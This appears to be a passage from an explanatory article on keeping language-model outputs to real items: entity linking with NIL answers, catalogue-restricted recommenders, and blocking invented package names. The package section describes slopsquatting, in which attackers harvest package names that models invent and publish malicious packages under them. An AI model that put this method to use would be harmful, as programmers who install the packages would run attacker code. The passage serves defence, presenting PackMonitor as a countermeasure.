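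The same experiments showed that a restricted model may also choose the wrong real name because of the order in which the candidates are listed. Noullet and colleagues shuffled the candidates in the prompt ten times and had each model pick the one to which it gave the highest probability. The F1 of a Qwen model ranged from 57.6 to 72.8 depending on the order. Every answer was a valid candidate, so checking that the names exist would not have caught any errors. The researchers removed the variation by changing how the model processes the list, so that each candidate appears to be in the same position, but this did not make the answers better on average.

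In *Select, Don't Train*, Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on nine sets of texts, including ShadowLink. A search program first retrieves 16 candidate entries. A language model then reads the passage with a description of each candidate and answers with one candidate's number or "None of the candidates". The best combination used GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model, with a search program trained for linking. It scored 83.8 on Shadow and 84.8 on Top, so the large gap between the two in 2021 had almost closed.

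Part of this is due to the search program, which found the right entry more often for Shadow (95.4%) than for Top (89.6%). Dividing the scores by these figures suggests that, when the right entry was among the candidates, the language model picked it roughly 88% of the time for the rarer namesakes and 95% for the common ones. The bias toward the popular entry is much weaker than it was, but it hasn't disappeared. In several news reports on sports matches, the candidates for "England" included the national football team, and the model chose the country.

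The wrong entries on a shortlist also matter. Polat and colleagues also tried Wikipedia's own search function and a standard keyword search over a curated dictionary of names. Both found the right Shadow entry in 82% to 84% of cases, but GPT-5.4-mini scored 59.7 with the candidates from Wikipedia's search and 74.8 with those from the dictionary. Polat and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia's search returned vaguer candidates, including disambiguation pages, which pass an existence check but are never the right answer.

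Making the shortlist longer has drawbacks too. *LELA* (2026), another linker based on language models, had the usual trade-off, in which longer shortlists included the right entry more often but the model chose less well from them.

### When the right entry is missing

Nearly all the scores so far leave out errors on names whose correct entry is missing from the knowledge base, the list that the linker uses. GENRE's F1 and the 2026 scores are "InKB" scores, which exclude such names, and ShadowLink contains only entities with a Wikipedia article. But no encyclopedia is complete. Sevgili and colleagues mention another Scott Young, a cricketer with a Scottish club, who had no Wikipedia article. If a text is about him and the linker has to choose a title, every available answer is wrong. In the terms used earlier, $c$ is zero for such names, and $w$ is one if the linker can't withhold an answer.

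Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Learn to Not Link*, distinguish two situations in which a phrase has no correct entry to link to. In the first, the text names a particular person or thing that has no entry. For example, a 1996 news report has the byline of a journalist named Peter Blackburn, but Wikipedia's candidates with that name were a bishop, a member of parliament and a badminton player. In the second, the phrase doesn't name a particular person or thing. For example, a passage on Hinduism mentions the householder stage of life, but the candidates were a novel and a film called *The Householder*.

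The correct answer in both situations is NIL, meaning that no entry on the list matches. Sevgili and colleagues list four common ways to predict it:

- The linker answers NIL when its search finds no candidates. This works for unusual names, but it can't catch the journalist, because the search finds three other Peter Blackburns.
- The linker scores the candidates and answers NIL if the best score is below a threshold.
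- NIL becomes an extra entry, which competes with the real candidates and wins if it gets the highest score.
- A separate classifier looks at the best candidate after the ranking, together with other evidence such as its score, and accepts or rejects it.

The threshold is the simplest way to add NIL to an existing linker, but it assumes that a wrong candidate will get a low score. Many linkers turn their raw scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ into probabilities with the formula

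$$P(e_i)=\frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}.$$

Suppose the right entry is missing and the three candidates have raw scores of −1 (a poor match), −8 and −9 (both much worse). The formula gives the first a probability of 99.9%. Adding 20 to all three scores would not change this result, because only the differences between them count. The division discards the evidence that none of the options was good, as renormalising does in constrained decoding.

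In *Reveal the Unknown*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) found such cases in medical texts. In one, the right entry was missing and the linker chose "hyperglycemia" with a score of 1.000. The threshold was 0.80, but even a threshold of 1 would have accepted this link. Raising the threshold also makes the linker reject more correct links.

The best threshold also varies from one collection to another. *DELICATE* (2025), which presents a linker for texts from different periods, tuned the threshold on two datasets and got markedly different values. On the dataset with few missing entities, the best F1 for NIL was only 0.176. A second version of the linker leaves the NIL decision to a language model, and it did substantially better on collections with many missing entities.

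### Teaching a linker to answer NIL

Dong and colleagues' own system, BLINKout, uses the third method. They added an artificial NIL entry to an existing linker called BLINK and trained the linker on names with no entry so that it could learn to recognize them. They compared this with a threshold on five sets of texts. Annotators had marked the missing entities by hand in one set, and the researchers created gaps in the other four by deleting entries or using an older version of the list. The table gives F1 for NIL answers alone, with the same underlying language model in both columns.

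| Texts and list | Names with no entry | Threshold | Learned NIL entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes, gaps marked by hand | 32.3% | 75.3 | 86.6 |
| Medical abstracts, a fifth of entries deleted | 20.8% | 53.4 | 64.7 |
| Medical abstracts, a tenth of entries deleted | 7.8% | 34.8 | 42.3 |
| Medical abstracts, list from 2014 | 5.2% | 30.5 | 48.2 |
| Wikipedia articles, list from 2017 | 1.5% | 23.8 | 33.0 |

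The learned entry did better in every row. A medical language model and further tuning raised its scores more, for example to 79.0 on the abstracts with the 2014 list. But detection gets harder as missing entities become rarer. On the Wikipedia articles, even the tuned version got two out of three of its NIL answers wrong. It found most of the missing entities, but there were so few of them that false alarms outnumbered correct detections.

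On the clinical notes, a linker that can't answer NIL must get at least 32.3% of the names wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 67.7%. BLINK reached 58.1% without NIL. Letting it answer NIL raised its accuracy to 80.1% with a threshold and 86.0% with the learned entry.

A model that can answer NIL, meaning that no entry exists, may wrongly give that answer for names that do have one. One clinical note contained "decreased HR", for a lowered heart rate, and the right entry was "bradycardia". A version of BLINKout with an extra training objective to improve its detection of missing entities answered NIL with a score of 0.947. The version without that objective chose the right entry.

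Zhu and colleagues tested how allowing NIL, the answer that a name has no entry, affects accuracy on news articles, using a version of BLINK that reads the passage and each candidate's description together. When NIL was not an option, the linker was right on 87.5% of names with an entry. When NIL was allowed and names without an entry were included, accuracy on names with an entry was 83.1%, and the linker recognised only 45.2% of those without one. Overall accuracy was 79.6%. They conclude that scores from tests that leave out missing entities may be inflated.

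Zhu and colleagues also built a dataset of nearly 10,000 examples for this problem, a third of which have NIL as the right answer. After training on these examples, the same kind of linker recognised 88.9% of the missing entities, while GENRE recognised 62.8% and got 57.0% of all the examples right. When the researchers removed every NIL example from the training data, all the models became much worse at detecting missing entities. With only a quarter of the examples in which the phrase names no particular thing, the models again detected missing entities reasonably well.

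In one of their examples, a passage lists a production company's films, including *Home Before Dark*. Wikipedia had no article on that film, but it did have one on an album with the same title. Three of the four linkers they compared chose the album. The fourth, which had also been trained to predict what type of thing a name refers to, answered NIL (no matching entry).

### Asking a language model whether anything fits

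A developer can offer a chat model NIL as an answer in the prompt. Santini, van Erp and Alam (2026), in *It's All About the Confidence*, tried two ways of doing this on 19th- and 20th-century newspapers, music periodicals and commentaries on Greek classics. They linked names to Wikidata, which has no entry for many people and places in old newspapers. Both methods used a search program to retrieve 20 to 50 candidates for each name. In the first, the model got a single prompt to pick the best candidate, or to return an empty answer if none matched. In the second, the model first had to answer yes or no to whether any candidate matched, and picked one only after a yes.

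With the single prompt, the models tended to choose an existing candidate even when none was right. Asking separately helped most in the newspaper collection where 43% of the names had no entry. F1 rose there in all four languages, for example from 0.593 to 0.647 in French and from 0.488 to 0.556 in German. In the commentaries, where only 2.4% of names had no entry, the separate question lowered F1 in all three languages, for example from 0.635 to 0.570 in French. The models then answered NIL too often, mostly for names that had an entry.

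The results were mixed even where missing entities were common, although Santini and colleagues describe the benefit there as consistent. In a second newspaper collection, where 26% of names had no entry, the separate question raised F1 in English from 0.672 to 0.723 but lowered it slightly in German and French. It helped in all three languages when the researchers used the language model only for names on which the search program was unsure. The separate question also did not always overcome the preference for existing candidates. In Swedish newspapers, a model that had to answer it still recognised only 18.4% of the missing entities and linked most of the others to real but incorrect entries.

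Even so, the newer systems scored well above the older ones. On the English music periodicals, where missing entities are also common, a multilingual version of GENRE scored 0.47, GPT-4o mini without a candidate search scored 0.60, and Santini and colleagues' system scored 0.70.

Santini and colleagues examined 100 answers that had been counted as wrong and found that 18 pointed to the right person or thing. In many of these cases, the annotators had marked the name as NIL, and Wikidata appears to have added an entry since. A test set's NIL labels can therefore become outdated as the list changes, even if its texts stay the same.

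Polat and colleagues looked at a related case, in which the right entry exists but the search program leaves it off the shortlist. The language model then has no correct candidate to choose, just as when the entity has no entry. The InKB score still counts "None of the candidates" as an error, so declining never improves a system's score. Polat and colleagues therefore also calculated a score that rewards this answer when the shortlist lacks the right entry. For GPT-5.4-mini with the keyword search, this raised the average from 86.3 to 90.7.

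The right entry was absent from 9.6% of these shortlists. The model answered "None of the candidates" in less than half of those cases, although the prompt instructed it to do so if nothing clearly matched. When it gave that answer, it was right three times out of four. The search program trained for linking left out the right entry only half as often, but the model then gave the "None" answer in just 35% of those cases. Polat and colleagues note that this program's candidates tend to resemble one another more, which makes the choice harder.

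Combined, these figures give a rough account of the four outcomes for GPT-5.4-mini with the keyword search. Out of a hundred names that have an entry, it linked about 86 correctly, withheld an answer for 5 and linked 8 or 9 to the wrong entry. It chose from a numbered list, so it had little opportunity to invent names. About 5 of the wrong links came from shortlists that didn't contain the right entry, where it should have declined.

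## Recommending only items from a catalogue

An entity linker has one right answer for each name, but several films or toys may suit the same customer. A recommender also rarely needs an answer like NIL, because a shop with thousands of products nearly always has something to offer. Conventional recommender systems can't invent products, since they only rank the items in a fixed catalogue. A language model writes a title, which may not match anything the shop sells.

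Wang and colleagues list two more remedies. Developers can replace titles with short codes, or skip generating text and compare a numerical summary of the customer's tastes with one of each item. Researchers judge all the remedies by the out-of-catalogue rate, the share of recommended items that are not in the catalogue. This includes real toys that the shop doesn't stock, so it is not quite a rate of fabrication.

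### Four routes to a real product

BIGRec, the recommender mentioned earlier that swaps in the nearest real item, comes from *A Bi-Step Grounding Paradigm for Large Language Models in Recommendation Systems* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned a language model (trained it further) on viewing histories, so that it reads a list of films someone has watched and writes the title of another. The model can write any title, including an invented one such as their example, "Iron Man (Sichuan dialect)", a film that may not exist but could well suit a viewer from Sichuan. The software converts the title into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and ranks all the real films by how close their embeddings are to it. The invented title therefore serves as a description of what the viewer might want, and to make ten recommendations, the software picks the ten real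 films nearest to that one title.

The ranking can also take popularity into account. Write $\hat D_i$ for the distance of item $i$, rescaled so that the nearest item has 0 and the farthest 1, and $P_i$ for its popularity, also between 0 and 1. BIGRec then ranks items by

$$\tilde D_i = \frac{\hat D_i}{(1+P_i)^{\gamma}},$$

where a larger $\gamma$ gives popularity more weight. With $\gamma = 1$, a best-seller ($P = 1$) at distance 0.15 gets a score of 0.075 and overtakes an obscure item ($P = 0$) at distance 0.10. The nearest item always stays first, because its distance is zero. Popularity can thus change most of the list, but it can't change which real item replaces the invented one at the top.

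In *Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built three designs, called RecLM, all on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. In each, the model learns to write a special marker before every item it recommends and another after it. The restriction to catalogue items applies only between the markers, so the model can otherwise chat normally.

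- RecLM-ret retrieves the item. At the opening marker, the software converts the model's internal state into an embedding and inserts the title of the nearest item in the catalogue. The model doesn't write the title itself.
- RecLM-cgen has the model write the title token by token under a prefix tree of all the titles in the catalogue. A second model first rewrites these titles to make them shorter and clearer.
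- RecLM-token gives each item a sequence of four codes, each with 256 possible values. The model writes the codes under a prefix tree, and the software looks up the item they stand for.

BIGRec and RecLM-ret choose an item in one step, so the result doesn't depend on which real titles share a first word with an invented one. The other two designs block tokens one at a time and can distort the odds as described earlier. Even so, Liao and colleagues found that these designs generally recommended more accurately than RecLM-ret. They suggest that retrieval loses accuracy when the model's internal state and the item embeddings are poorly aligned, whereas a model that writes the title can use everything it has learned about the customer at each token.

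The prefix tree took little time to build and use. Building one for a million titles took 30 seconds, and producing recommendations for 10,000 users took 8 minutes 45 seconds, only 8 seconds longer than with a catalogue of 10,000 titles. A less obvious drawback of retrieval was worse performance in mathematics. After training on toy purchases, RecLM-ret solved 34.0% of a standard set of school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1% for the original model and 76.7% for RecLM-cgen.

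The rewriting model in RecLM-cgen changed the title of the game *Ukrainian Ball in Search of Gas* to "Gas Quest", the film *Batman: Bad Blood* to "Batman: Dark Knight Down", and *Batman vs. Robin* to "Batman vs. The Court of Owls". Software that keeps a record of the changes can match each new title to a real product, so the out-of-catalogue rate is zero. But a customer who searches for the new title elsewhere might find nothing, so a shop that uses this method should display the original title.

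### An untuned model and 50,000 toys

Liao and colleagues tested the systems on catalogues of computer games from the online shop Steam, films from Amazon, and toys from Amazon. For each of 10,000 customers per catalogue, they held back the last item the customer had interacted with and asked each system for ten recommendations based on the earlier items. The hit rate at 10 is the share of customers whose list contains the held-back item.

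Restriction had its largest effect on the toy catalogue, which has 49,985 products. Llama 3 without training in recommendation had an out-of-catalogue rate of 90.99% and a hit rate of 0.0039. With the prefix tree, the out-of-catalogue rate fell to 4.16% and the hit rate rose to 0.0354. SASRec, a conventional recommender that learns from the order in which customers choose items, had a hit rate of 0.0589.

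Out of 10,000 customers, the free model found the held-back toy for about 39, the restricted model for 354 and SASRec for 589. Ten toys picked at random would have included it for about 2. The restricted model therefore did much more than complete random titles. Its probabilities for real toys contained useful information that was lost when the free model recommended invented names. GPT-4o, a much stronger model than Llama 3 8B, did no better than the free Llama. It found the held-back toy for about 31 customers in 10,000, and 89.57% of its recommendations were outside the catalogue.

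The gain looks smaller when compared with the number of items replaced. In full lists of ten, the unrestricted model recommended about 9.1 items from outside the catalogue and the restricted model about 0.4. The restriction replaced about 8.7 items per list and added about 0.03 hits, or one extra hit for every 276 replacements.

The other 275 replacements were not necessarily bad suggestions. Only the one held-back item counts as a hit, so at most one of the ten recommendations can be scored as right, however good the list is. If every other item counted as an error, SASRec would be wrong 99.4% of the time. The data show that $f$ fell by about 0.87, but they can't show how much of that went to $c$ and how much to $w$. The hit rate is useful for comparing systems on the same customers, but it doesn't measure how many recommendations were suitable.

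In one of the published examples, a customer's history included several Barbie dolls and three numbered Barbie fashion packs, and the held-back item was pack number 8. A version of RecLM recommended only Barbie dolls, which counted as a miss. That is a harsh test, because many of the dolls were reasonable suggestions for someone who collects Barbie products. But at least three were already in the customer's history. Those recommendations were useless even though the products were real, and no check against the catalogue would remove them.

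The remaining 4.16% also needs explaining, since a prefix tree should allow no unlisted titles. The untuned model had only an instruction to write the marker that switches the tree on, and it probably wrote without restriction when it omitted the marker. In a separate test, Liao and colleagues placed the request for recommendations between two mathematics problems. The untuned model wrote exactly ten opening markers in only 39.6% of its answers about toys, while RecLM-cgen, which was trained to use the marker, did so every time. Because of the instruction, the free and restricted runs also had different prompts, so the tree may not account for the whole improvement.

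### Training, repeats and the same restriction

Liao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 on recommendations, then ran it with and without the prefix tree. The arrows in the table point from the unrestricted version to the restricted one.

| Catalogue | Model | Out of catalogue | Repeated items | Hit rate at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Untuned | 15.26% → 2.59% | 2.06% → 0 | 0.0230 → 0.0261 |
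| Steam | Fine-tuned | 1.75% → 0 | 2.33% → 0 | 0.0731 → 0.0749 |
| Movies | Untuned | 52.52% → 11.91% | 3.15% → 0 | 0.0049 → 0.0246 |
| Movies | Fine-tuned | 17.48% → 0 | 39.26% → 0 | 0.1331 → 0.1400 |
| Toys | Untuned | 90.99% → 4.16% | 2.10% → 0 | 0.0039 → 0.0354 |
| Toys | Fine-tuned | 35.85% → 0 | 34.57% → 0 | 0.0400 → 0.0581 |

In all three catalogues, training without a restriction produced more hits than a restriction without training. The difference was small for toys (0.0400 against 0.0354) but more than fivefold for films. On toys, the fine-tuned model got more hits even though more than a third of the items it recommended were not in the catalogue. For a shop that cares about sales, teaching the model what customers choose was more useful than stopping it from naming products that don't exist, although the two methods together worked best.

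The fine-tuned model's improvement on toys, from 0.0400 to 0.0581, came partly from removing repeats, which made up a third of the items in its free lists, and not only from removing unlisted items. RecLM's software counts how often each branch of the prefix tree has been used and closes it when no unused titles remain. This prevents repeats, but it is separate from checking that a title exists. Without it, a free list of ten toys could have contained as few as three different real products. The restricted list always contained ten, which gave it more chances to include the held-back one.

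Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026), in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, ran a similar comparison without blocking repeats. They fine-tuned the same Llama model on film ratings and tested the same weights with and without a prefix tree. With the tree, the out-of-catalogue rate fell from 2.08% to zero, but the share of repeated items rose from 3.12% to 4.86%. The hit rate fell from 7.47% to 7.43%, a difference of about two users out of 4,995. This fits the idea that blocking repeats explains part of RecLM's gain, but it doesn't prove it, because so few of the unrestricted model's items were outside the catalogue that replacing them could not have changed the hit rate much.

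Changing the format of the titles in the same system mattered more. The film database stores them in the form "Matrix, The (1999)", and no single token begins more than 1.8% of them. When Goksu and colleagues moved the article to the front, 18.4% of the titles began with the same token. The hit rate fell from 12.47% to 10.67%, and the number of different films recommended fell from 1,859 to 1,606, although every recommended film was in the catalogue in both cases.

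One would expect this if the outcome of token-by-token blocking depends on spelling, as in the earlier *Silver Lantern* example. Once the model has generated "The", it is limited to a fifth of the catalogue, with little information about which film will follow. However, the new format also changed the model's training text, and Goksu and colleagues trained each version only once, so they don't attribute the whole difference to the tree.

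One advantage of a prefix tree of titles is that a developer can replace it. Liao and colleagues trained a model on films and then gave it the tree for toys. With no training on toys, it reached a hit rate of 0.0503, well above the untuned model's 0.0354 and not far below SASRec's 0.0589. The model had evidently learned something about recommending that carried over to new products, and the tree supplied their names.

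Eight of the systems that Liao and colleagues tested on toys, including some by other researchers, had an out-of-catalogue rate of zero. Their hit rates ranged from 0.0371 to 0.0790. BIGRec scored 0.0405, RecLM-ret 0.0596, RecLM-cgen 0.0657 and RecLM-token 0.0714. (RecLM-cgen's figure includes further training, such as a loss function that ignores the tokens the tree would block.) PALR, a fine-tuned model with no restriction, scored 0.0438, slightly more than BIGRec, although 37% of its items were not in the catalogue and nearly 30% were repeats. The comparison isn't entirely fair to BIGRec, because PALR also learned from SASRec's recommendations. But it shows that replacing every invented title with its nearest real neighbour doesn't by itself make a recommender better than one that still invents titles.

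### Models that write codes instead of titles

Some recommenders hardly ever name a nonexistent item, even without a restriction. *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (2023) introduced TIGER, a small model of about 13 million parameters that reads the codes of a customer's previous items and writes the code of the next one. As in RecLM-token, each code has four parts with 256 possible values each. The first three come from the item's description, so similar items share the beginning of their codes, and the fourth distinguishes items that would otherwise have the same code.

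A four-part code has about 4.3 billion possible combinations, but the catalogues contained only 10,000 to 20,000 products. A code picked at random would therefore be valid less than once in 200,000 tries. Only about 0.1% to 1.6% of the codes in TIGER's lists of ten were invalid.

Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Closing the Performance Gap in Generative Recommenders with Collaborative Tokenization*, found even lower rates when they trained TIGER themselves and compared it with their own model, MARIUS, with no restriction on either.

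| Catalogue | Codes written by each model | Invalid, TIGER | Invalid, MARIUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 243,030 | 87 | 7 |
| Films and TV | 1,239,600 | 895 | 119 |
| Pet supplies | 5,948,000 | 261 | 14 |

They conclude that such models don't need constrained decoding in practice. This is much stronger evidence about the models themselves than a rate of zero under a prefix tree.

The obvious explanation is their training. TIGER and MARIUS were trained almost entirely on sequences of valid codes, so they have no other material from which to build a plausible wrong one. Llama 3's training text included many product names, which it can combine into new ones. However, TIGER and MARIUS can't answer a question or explain a recommendation in words. Invalid codes are also easier to deal with than invalid titles. Nobody could mistake a code such as 7, 1, 4, 0 for the name of a toy, and when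 the software finds no matching product, it drops the code and moves on to the model's next choice.

A valid code is not necessarily a good recommendation. With the codes Lepage and colleagues designed, MARIUS had a hit rate of 15.0% on video games, 9.9% on films and TV, and 5.3% on pet supplies. Invalid codes were rarest in pet supplies, the category with the lowest hit rate.

The conventional recommenders in such comparisons may not be trained as well as they could be. Lepage and colleagues raised SASRec's hit rate on an older collection of toy purchases from 6.49% to 9.94% by training it with a better loss function and more varied data. Liao and colleagues used different data, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but their 0.0589 for SASRec may well understate what a conventional system can do. If so, the restricted Llama model was further behind than it seems.

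### When is a title in the catalogue?

A computer can check whether an item exists by looking up its code, but when a model writes titles freely, the answer depends on how closely a title has to match a catalogue entry. Ravikumar (2026) examines this problem most thoroughly in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, which audits four models that recommended items without any restriction or special training.

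Exact matching is too strict because models often write a correct title in a slightly different form. Even after differences such as accents were removed, it recognised only 49.6% of the items that a human annotator found in the catalogue. Most researchers therefore use fuzzy matching, which accepts titles that are similar enough. One common rule compares the sets of words in two titles and gives a perfect score when one set contains the other. If the catalogue contains a short or cut-off title, this rule accepts any longer title that includes the same words, even for a different product. A rule that takes the full length of both titles into account avoids that error but rejects *Se7en*, because the film database lists it as "Seven (a.k.a. Se7en) (1995)".

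Ravikumar compared the rules with human judgments of 201 recommendations. For each one, the annotator saw eight similar catalogue entries and marked the one that referred to the same item, if any did. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the same task. The table gives the out-of-catalogue rates implied by each method's published errors. The sample deliberately included many doubtful titles, so the rates for films and businesses are higher than for recommendations in general.

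| Who or what decides | Films | Local businesses | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 7% | 35% | 53% |
| Language model | 9% | 43% | 54% |
| Fuzzy match, shared words | 0% | 30% | 24% |
| Fuzzy match, full length | 14% | 53% | 90% |
| Exact match | 42% | 54% | 95% |

The measured rate for the same 78 toy recommendations can thus range from 24% to 95%. The shared-words rule is even more lenient in normal use, where it searches the whole catalogue of 890,874 toys instead of eight entries. There it counted 93.8% of the toy recommendations as being in the catalogue, while the annotator's judgments implied 48.9%. A developer who relied on this rule would see an out-of-catalogue rate of about 6% and might decide that no restriction was needed.

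Ravikumar adopted the language model as the judge because its overall rates were closest to the annotator's across the three catalogues. It was less reliable on individual items, disagreeing with the annotator about 22% of the toys, often over sizes and numbered versions of a product. Its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so it is good enough for estimating a rate, but not for deciding whether to show a particular toy to a customer. The only annotator could see the model's verdict while labelling, so the true disagreement may be larger.

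The figure of 90.99% for the untuned Llama model may overstate how often it invented toys. In Liao and colleagues' data, titles averaged about 6 tokens for games, 10 for films and 16 for toys, and the model's out-of-catalogue rates were 15%, 53% and 91%. Longer titles are harder to reproduce word for word. A toy's title may include the brand, the pack size and a phrase like "Colors May Vary", and a model that leaves out one of these has still named a real toy. If Liao and colleagues matched titles strictly, some of the 8.7 items that the prefix tree replaced in each list were real toys with misquoted titles. In those cases the tree may have only corrected the wording, much as it did when chat models linked names to encyclopedia entries. Other toys may have been real products missing from the catalogue, which had only 49,985 entries.

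### Stated confidence and a better prompt

For the main part of the audit, Ravikumar gave each model the 30 most recent choices of about 300 users per catalogue and asked for ten recommendations, along with a confidence rating from 0 to 100. The catalogues contained 62,423 films, 150,346 local businesses from the review site Yelp, and the 890,874 Amazon toys. The models ran in May 2026. Their out-of-catalogue rates, as judged by the language model, were as follows:

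| Model | Films | Local businesses | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 2.0% | 11.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6% | 12.9% | 53.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.7% | 38.7% | 61.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 50.6% |

How often a model invents items depends far more on the catalogue than on the model. Ravikumar's explanation is that models have seen film titles many times in training because films appear all over the internet, while most toys appear only on a few shopping pages. Restricting recommendations to the catalogue would therefore change little for films, but for toys it would have to replace about half of every list, and a user couldn't tell from the output which items had been replaced.

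The models' confidence ratings don't help with this. The average rating stayed between 67 and 86 for every combination of model and catalogue, while the share of items that were in the catalogue ranged from 39.0% to 99.4%. Each model stayed close to its own typical rating, around 73 for Claude and 85 for Mistral, whatever it was recommending. As a result, all four models were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys, by 24 to 43 points. The toys Mistral recommended were in the catalogue 52.1% of the time for users whose held-back item was relatively popular, but only 28.2% of the time for users with more obscure tastes. Its confidence was nearly the same for both groups.

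Ravikumar suspects that the models rated how good a recommendation was rather than how likely the item was to exist. A request for confidence can naturally be read either way, and a made-up toy can fit a customer's taste perfectly.

Leaving out the items with the lowest ratings, a form of abstention, did little to improve the lists. Ravikumar used another 100 users per catalogue to find cut-offs that would keep about 95%, 90%, 85% or 80% of the real items, and then removed everything below the cut-off. This would remove many invented items and few real ones if the invented items had lower ratings. Across 48 combinations of model, catalogue and cut-off, the out-of-catalogue rate fell by at most 1.65 percentage points, and the median change was 0.02 points. In 18 combinations, the rate was higher among the remaining items than in the full list. With the strictest cut-off, for example, the rate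 for Mistral's toy recommendations rose from 49.3% to 50.0%.

This is strong evidence against filtering by stated confidence, but not against abstention in general. Ravikumar chose stated confidence because it works with any commercial model. The audit didn't test the feasible mass, which is the share of probability the model puts on allowed tokens. It also didn't test models that had learned to recommend from a particular catalogue.

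Changing the prompt reduced out-of-catalogue recommendations much more than abstention did. Ravikumar tested a prompt that explicitly referred to the catalogue on two of the models, using the Yelp businesses. Llama's out-of-catalogue rate fell from 12.9% to 1.5%, a drop about seven times the largest improvement from abstention, and its average confidence rose from 75.4 to 85.6. Claude's rate also fell, from 14.4% to 8.9%, but its average confidence dropped from 67.2 to 53.0.

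The new prompt changed which businesses the models recommended as well as how the models rated them, but the audit only checked whether the recommended businesses were in the catalogue. A model could do better on that check by recommending only well-known chains, whether or not the user would want to eat there.

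## Installing software packages that exist

Most programs rely on packages, which are bundles of code that other programmers have published in an online registry. The main registry for Python is PyPI, with about 857,000 names, and the main one for JavaScript is npm, with about 4.2 million. A command such as `pip install`, followed by a package's name, downloads the package so that a program can use it.

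Language models often write these commands and invent some of the names in them. A command with an invented name usually fails, but Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, describes how an attacker can exploit the mistake. Anyone with an email address can publish a package, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, collect the names it invents and publish malicious packages under those names. If the model later suggests one of them and a programmer installs it, the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer. Registration is free, and Churilov estimates that querying five models on a large scale costs about $1,160. Security researchers call the attack slopsquatting, a word that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software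 Foundation.

### How often models invent package names

Joseph Spracklen and others made the first large measurement, with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. They found that 19.7% of the recommended packages did not exist, a figure that Liu and colleagues, among others, still quote. Commercial models averaged 5.2%, compared with 21.7% for open ones.

In April 2026, Churilov put the same set of about 40,000 questions to five newer models, and later checked the package names against the live registries. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, inventing 3.63% of the packages it mentioned, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 4.09%. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini were between 4.77% and 5.02%. DeepSeek V3.2 is an open model, so the gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least near the top. But the best model in the earlier study had a rate of 3.59%, so the leading models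 have hardly improved.

These rates depend on what counts as an invented name. The name in a Python import statement can differ from the package's name in the registry. For example, `import cv2` loads the package `opencv-python`. Churilov at first counted many such correct imports as inventions, and fixing this and some smaller errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, point out a similar error in earlier studies. Modules that come with Python, such as `math`, can look invented because PyPI doesn't list them. Allowing for this reduced the Python rate for eight small models from 32.3% to 24.7%.

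All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registers one of these names can reach users of models from four companies at once, but the registries' rules prevent outsiders from registering some of the names.

### How PackMonitor blocks unlisted names

Most defences reduce fabrication without eliminating it. Djire and colleagues tested seven of them in four programming languages, on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Retrieval from the registry lowered the average fabrication rate the most, from 29.7% to 18.1%, but in JavaScript it raised the rate for seven of the eight models.

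PackMonitor, the system by Liu and colleagues, instead prevents the model from writing unlisted package names in install commands. A parser reads the answer as the model writes it and sorts the text into ordinary language, ordinary code and install commands. When a line in a code block begins with `pip install`, the parser switches on a second component, which controls every package name until the line ends.

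The second part is an automaton, a map of the listed names that shows which letters can follow those already written. A token usually contains several letters, so the software checks each possible token against the automaton letter by letter and blocks any that doesn't fit a listed name. The software allows a space or a new line only after a complete name. Because the automaton works with letters, it accepts every way of splitting a name into tokens, which avoids the problem described earlier with a prefix tree that stores only one.

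Liu and colleagues built the automaton from 706,618 PyPI names. Building it takes about four seconds, but the software does this only once and then loads the result in less than a tenth of a second. They tested PackMonitor with HFuzzer, a program in which one model writes coding requests that are likely to make another invent packages. They ran each of five models for 1,000 rounds with the restriction and 1,000 without it.

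| Model | Names without restriction | Invented | Names with PackMonitor | Invented | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1,847 | 155 (8.39%) | 1,648 | 0 | ×1.13 |
| CodeLlama | 1,004 | 63 (6.27%) | 1,514 | 0 | ×1.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 553 | 18 (3.25%) | 529 | 0 | ×1.07 |
| Llama 3 | 1,623 | 80 (4.93%) | 1,526 | 0 | ×1.28 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1,979 | 113 (5.71%) | 1,938 | 0 | ×1.08 |

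The longest delay, for CodeLlama, was just under 0.6 seconds per answer.

### Is the replacement the right package?

Liu and colleagues did not test whether the packages suited the requests. Their results show that $f$, the invented share, fell to zero, but not how much of that share was replaced by right answers and how much by real but wrong ones.

Liu and colleagues counted the names to check that PackMonitor doesn't work by suppressing recommendations. The totals stayed similar, except that CodeLlama's rose by half, and they conclude that the models still recommend as many packages as before. The counts are weaker evidence than they look, because the other four models' totals would be much the same if every invented name had been removed without being replaced. Together, those totals fell by 361 names, and the unrestricted answers had contained 366 invented ones. HFuzzer also generates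 its requests during each run, and the models' answers are partly random, so small differences between two runs prove little either way.

PackMonitor's list has no "none of these" option, so a model that has started writing an invented package name usually has to finish with a real one.

Scores on HumanEval, a general programming test, can't be used to tell whether these real names are right. Its tasks involve writing short functions, not install commands, so PackMonitor had nothing to restrict and left every score unchanged.

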